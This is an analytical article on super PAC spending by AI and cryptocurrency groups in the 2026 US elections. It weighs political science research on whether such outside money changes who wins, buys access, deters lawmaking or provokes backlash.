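| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Mostly Congress | Support for likely winners, heavy attacks on one critic |
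| Public First | Anthropic (nonprofit arm only), individual donors | Stronger AI safeguards | Congress | Support for allies, often against Leading the Future |
| Fairshake | Cryptocurrency companies | Favorable cryptocurrency rules | Congress | Small sums for favorites, very large sums against a few critics |
| American Future | DraftKings and FanDuel | No local taxes on betting | Illinois Legislature | Support for incumbents and newcomers |

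Meta usually left AI out of its ads, as other groups did. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad calling Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior," according to The Texas Tribune. The ad mentioned technology investment and China but not AI, and Gober won the nomination. Brown found that the AI and cryptocurrency groups' ads in Illinois mostly promised to fight President Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries.

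Meta differed more in spending alone. A legislator who favors light regulation of AI helps Google and Microsoft as much as Meta, so if one company pays for the campaign by itself, its competitors benefit without paying. Spending alone makes more sense if Meta wanted something its competitors didn't, such as laws that make app stores check children's ages.

### What did the AI groups get for $79 million?

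AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, which Stan cites. More than a quarter of the money went to one primary in Manhattan. The other 67 seats got an average of about $850,000 each.

#### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on large AI developers, entered the Democratic primary for an open seat in Congress in October 2025. Groups tied to OpenAI's investors soon began attacking him. One early ad warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Meta had made the same argument when it launched its national group a few weeks earlier.

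Published totals for the race differ by about $8 million:

| Published in 2026 | Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Michigan Public | More than $15 million | Groups linked to OpenAI's investors and to Anthropic, the day before the vote |
| October 29 | Sledge | $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| November 5 | Stan | About $23.1 million | More than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores, about $15 million from Public First for him |

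The June figure is lower because it came out before the groups had reported all their spending. The two later totals differ by about $1.8 million, close to the nearly $2 million that You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, had spent for Bores by June. Stan's figure for Public First may therefore include Larsen's money.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, although his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. If Leading the Future only wanted to keep Bores out of Congress, it succeeded. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get a clearly friendlier member for its $8.1 million. According to Michigan Public's story, written before the vote, the ads had mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field. If so, he might have done worse without them.

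#### The general election

Both networks then cut their spending. By the end of October, they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Leading the Future could have spent more. It had about $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and still had just over $20 million after the vote.

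Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races, which is roughly $3 million if that figure covers these two networks. That is less than any published estimate of what AI groups spent on the South Carolina Senate race alone, where they backed the Republican, Darline Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put the amount at nearly $4.1 million, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) at $4.5 million, and Stan at $4.8 million. Some of the money helped Graham in her primary runoff, which would not count as general election spending, and some may have come after Sledge's article. Independent analysts may also have rated the seat safe, and so not contested, for most of the campaign, since Newsweek called the result one of the night's most shocking.

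Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline." The race was the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election, according to Stan.

Smaller spending efforts did little better. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina, but she lost in November. Public First spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in an Alabama primary, and he then lost the general election in a district redrawn to favor his party. But it also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost.

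In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That fits the close races, but most of the candidates the AI networks backed in November ran in safe seats and won. The networks may have had other reasons for wanting those wins.

### Fairshake's 92%

Fairshake's record shows that a high win rate can mean little. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

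The largest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won his way back to the Senate in 2026 even though the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million to stop him. The industry had spent about $40 million against him in 2024, when he lost his seat, and Fairshake took credit for that defeat. The simplest explanation is that 2024 was a good year for Republicans in Ohio and 2026 was a bad one, and that the money mattered less in both years than Fairshake said.

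White found that AI and cryptocurrency groups, counted together, backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the losing money was spent in Ohio, so the number of races is a better guide than the dollars. Many of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere, and some would have lost no matter how much help they got.

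### Does outside money change who wins?

Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that the AI groups' spending was "a real experiment" in whether money could sway these races. Nobody can see how the same candidates would have done without the money, but political scientists have found ways around this problem. Their results bear on four ways spending might matter: changing who wins, getting a company access to the winners, deterring lawmakers from writing bills, and provoking a backlash that hurts the donor.

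The 2010 *Citizens United* ruling created a natural experiment. About half the states, including Texas, had to drop their bans or caps on independent spending by companies. The rest, including California and Illinois, had no such rules, so their laws didn't change.

Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, compared the two groups of states before and after the ruling. They found that it raised a Republican's chance of winning a state house race by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more in several states. An earlier version, *Money Talks* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2012), explains the method, which estimates how much more the Republican win rate changed in the states that lost their rules than in the others. National trends should cancel out because they affect both groups. That version covered 31,080 state legislative races from 2000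 to 2010 and found a smaller effect of two to three points.

A rise of 4 points would give Republicans about four extra seats in a chamber of 100, enough to change control of a closely divided chamber. But the 2012 version covered only one election after the ruling, in 2010, which was an exceptionally good year for Republicans. If the Republican wave happened to be stronger in the states that had banned corporate spending, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to the ruling. The researchers also had little data on the spending itself, because most states did not require full disclosure.

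Later work is consistent with this. *After citizens united* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) used a similar design and found strong evidence that lifting the restrictions helped Republicans and made legislatures more conservative. The size of the effect depended on the strength of labor unions in the state and how closely business interests sided with the Republican Party. The paper found no effect on polarization. *The Impact of Citizens United* (Balles, 2024) looked at races for governor and found that the Republican share of television ads rose by 11 percentage points after states lost their bans, and by 16 points where the ban had covered only companies. This helps explain how the ruling could have changed results, though a larger share of ads doesn't necessarily lead to a larger share of votes.

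These studies support the idea that outside money can change who wins, but they don't apply well to Meta because they measure whether a Republican or a Democrat takes the seat. Meta backed both parties, and most of its known spending came before primaries, where the choice was usually between members of the same party.

#### Primaries and general elections

Experiments on voters apply better to Meta's spending. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign mails, calls or visits randomly chosen voters, and researchers later compare their choices with those of voters it didn't contact. In general elections, the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero.

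Kalla and Broockman attribute this mainly to party labels. By November, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard the arguments, so they learn little from another mailer. Contact early in a campaign did move some voters, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label.

On this evidence, Meta was right to concentrate on primaries and to advertise in the last few weeks before the vote, and it had good reason not to spend much in November. However, the experiments mostly tested mail, phone calls and visits, while Meta's first Texas ads were digital. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for the effect of television and online ads in general elections was also zero, but they had less evidence for it.

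In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied more than 4,500 general election races from 2000 to 2018. One of their methods was to compare neighboring counties in different television markets, where viewers see different numbers of political ads. They found that an ad had two to four times as much effect in races for governor or Congress as in a presidential race, and 10 to 19 times as much in other statewide races, such as those for attorney general or treasurer. Voters know less about the candidates in these races, so an ad can change their minds more easily.

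This suggests that Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero is too low for some offices. Ads might work even better for state legislative candidates, who are less familiar still, but the study did not cover them. It did cover state treasurers, whose job is much like that of the Texas comptroller. Meta's candidate for comptroller, Kelly Hancock, still lost his primary by more than 33 points. An effect ten times as large as a very small one can still be small, and half a million dollars doesn't buy many ads in a state as large as Texas.

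Results from 2026 also look better in primaries. Cryptocurrency groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it, or 64%, backed winners, according to White. In the general election they spent $69.5 million on losing bets in competitive races or on underdogs, and $13.5 million on a winning bet. Ohio distorts this comparison too. Even in primaries, a group can get a good record by waiting to see who is ahead before spending. In Illinois, Fairshake spent about $817,000 against Robert Peters, a state senator running for Congress, who lost. IPM Newsroom noted that he finished so far back that the money may have made no difference.

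The evidence that spending changes results is even weaker when an incumbent is running. *The Impact of Outside Group Expenditures in U.S. House Elections, 2010-2014*, a 2017 conference paper, found that outside spending had no statistical effect on congressional races with an incumbent. If the same is true of state primaries, the $215,000 that Meta spent on eight Texas House incumbents probably changed few votes.

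### Does it get a company access to the winners?

Meta most likely wanted access when it helped candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge thinks the AI networks had the same motive when they spent on safe seats in Congress. He told The Intercept's podcast that the goal "may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress." He added that a few may be enough, since blocking a law takes fewer legislators than passing one.

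White says cryptocurrency groups do the same to reward loyalty and improve their win rates. In 2024, the industry's advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

An experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016 gives the best evidence that donations buy access. A political organization asked congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. It told a random selection of the offices that the people coming were donors. Senior officials made themselves available to those groups three to four times as often. The donors were individuals, though, and the experiment could not show whether the meetings changed any votes.

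Access does not necessarily make a company richer. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo?*, studied close elections for Congress and state offices in which a company had donated to one of the candidates. The winner of a very close race is nearly random, so the researchers could compare companies whose candidate barely won with companies whose candidate barely lost. The first group's share prices did no better, although they should have if politicians repaid donors with valuable favors. A second test, based on changing expectations about who would win Senate races, also found no benefit.

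This is good evidence against large favors from individual politicians, but it has two limits in Meta's case. The donations studied were direct gifts, mostly small because of legal caps, while a super PAC can spend much more on one candidate. The design would also miss any benefit a company gets whichever candidate wins. For example, if both candidates fear a company, it gains nothing extra when its favorite wins.

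Access to legislators fits Meta's positive ads and its preference for incumbents better than the other routes to influence do. But Meta has so many lobbyists in Washington and Sacramento that it can hardly have had trouble getting meetings. A legislator who has benefited from $27,000 in advertising may return a call faster, but that is a modest gain from a $65 million fund.

### Can money change laws without changing who wins?

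The strongest evidence that outside spending affects state laws comes from Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*. They also used *Citizens United*, but studied state policy instead of election results. For 2010 to 2016, they compared each state that had to drop its ban with a weighted mix of unaffected states whose policies had moved in nearly the same way from 2000 to 2009.

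They looked at five policies, chosen because businesses care about them to different degrees:

- Corporate income tax rates ended up about 4% lower than they otherwise would have been. In the eight states that had banned spending by companies but not by unions, they were about 8% lower.
- Rules on lawsuits moved in favor of the businesses that people sue, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.
- Laws on abortion, guns and the government's power to take private property showed no significant change.

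The tax effect is smaller than it may sound, equivalent to a 7% rate falling to about 6.7%. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, summarizes the finding by saying that lawmakers "cut corporate tax rates by 4 to 8 percent." But the study compares a state's tax rate with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been, so a state could show the effect by keeping its rate unchanged while similar states raised theirs.

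The pattern across the five policies is more persuasive than any single number. Only the two policies with the broadest effects on companies changed. If the ruling had simply put more conservatives in office, abortion and gun laws should have changed too. But five policies are not many, and the effect on lawsuit rules was about the same whether or not the state had also banned union spending. The researchers had expected a stronger effect where only company spending had been banned.

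Abdul-Razzak and colleagues found no effect on policy, but the policy they studied was how much money states pass on to local governments. Gilens and colleagues respond that companies as a group have little reason to care about those transfers, which seems right.

Of the subjects in this research, lawsuit rules matter most to Meta. States can cap damages or make punitive damages harder to win, and after the trials of 2026 such rules could be worth billions of dollars to the company in future cases. Most voters ignore technical subjects like corporate tax and lawsuit rules, so a legislator who votes for a lower damages cap is unlikely to be criticized for it in the next campaign. Data centers did draw voters' attention in 2026, so the study gives much less reason to think that money could have bought a friendly vote on them.

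Gilens and colleagues estimate an average effect over seven years and many companies. The first winning candidates Meta backed will have been in office for a few weeks when the 2027 legislative sessions begin, so any similar effect from Meta's spending would take years to appear.

#### Deterrence

Independent spending rose by 127% in the states that lost their bans, compared with 48% elsewhere, but spending by companies and unions still came to only about a fifth of what the candidates raised. Gilens and colleagues suggest that the possibility of spending may matter most, because companies don't need to spend enormous sums if officeholders know that they are watching and could spend more when their interests are at stake.

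The study did not test this explanation. Lower taxes could also have come from access, or from newly elected legislators who were friendlier to business than others in their party. Deterrence is hard to observe because there is no record of the bills legislators decided not to write.

Before the Bores primary, Molly White told NPR that a major aim of the AI super PACs was to send a message to others running for office. One new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, she said, but the winning side could use the result "as sort of a threat towards other candidates." The result didn't give either side a strong threat. Other legislators learned that writing an AI safety law could attract $8.1 million in attacks and nearly twice as much in support, and that a candidate with similar views could win.

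Fairshake relied on politicians' fear more than any other group did. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and one of Fairshake's backers, boasted in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." White argues that Brown's return to the Senate has badly weakened this threat. That is probably true for senators in close general elections, but House members who face primaries in safe seats still have reason to worry, because Fairshake's spending was much more effective in those races.

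Meta's $65 million fund, which the company hardly touched, could work as a deterrent. It is the kind of reserve that Gilens and colleagues describe, and at least one California legislator said it frightened him. But the spending traced to Meta's own groups went toward praising candidates, and none went toward attacks. That makes the threat less convincing, although California Leads, which Meta helped fund, worked alongside groups that did run attacks.

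If legislators in Texas, Illinois and California introduce noticeably fewer AI bills in their 2027 sessions than legislators in states where Meta spent nothing, that would be some evidence that the spending deters them. Its effect would still be hard to separate from that of voters' anger about data centers, which pushes legislators to introduce more bills.

### Can it backfire?

Voters' opinion of the AI industry got much worse while the money was being spent. In March 2026 Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told Brown that people were wary of the technology "but they don't know what to think yet." By May, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, according to a Gallup survey cited by Newsweek. In November voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them.

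The Gallup result on opposition to data centers doesn't show how many voters object to AI money in politics. Politicians and campaigners evidently thought some did. In April, a group of advocacy organizations urged Democrats to reject help from Leading the Future, according to Axios. During the general election, Sledge noticed candidates competing to appear more willing to regulate AI.

Newsweek goes further and says that the AI industry's allies were the most likely to lose. It had scored every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This is weak evidence, because Newsweek's scores also show Republicans leaning toward the industry on data centers, so most of the Republicans who won may be boosters too. In a year when voters turned against Republicans, many boosters would have lost even if nobody cared about AI. Showing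 that their AI records hurt them would require comparing them with skeptical Republicans in equally close districts.

South Carolina is the best evidence of a backlash, because Andrews put data centers in her ads and won a seat that few had expected a Democrat to win. Kalla and Broockman's work gives some reason to think the ads helped. They found lasting persuasion in general elections only in rare situations, one of which was when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side worked hard to find voters who would care. But Democrats also won Senate races that night in Ohio, Iowa, Texas, Maine and Kansas, so a good year for the party may have helped Andrews more than her ads did.

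Meta ran the same risk on a smaller scale. Its ads about taxes and schools gave opponents no unpopular position to attack, but Demi Palecek in Illinois and Tom Steyer in California attacked Meta's sponsorship instead. Palecek's opponent lost, while Steyer's opponent, Xavier Becerra, came first, probably because voters already knew him well. If so, Meta's support is riskiest for the little-known candidates who would otherwise gain the most from advertising.
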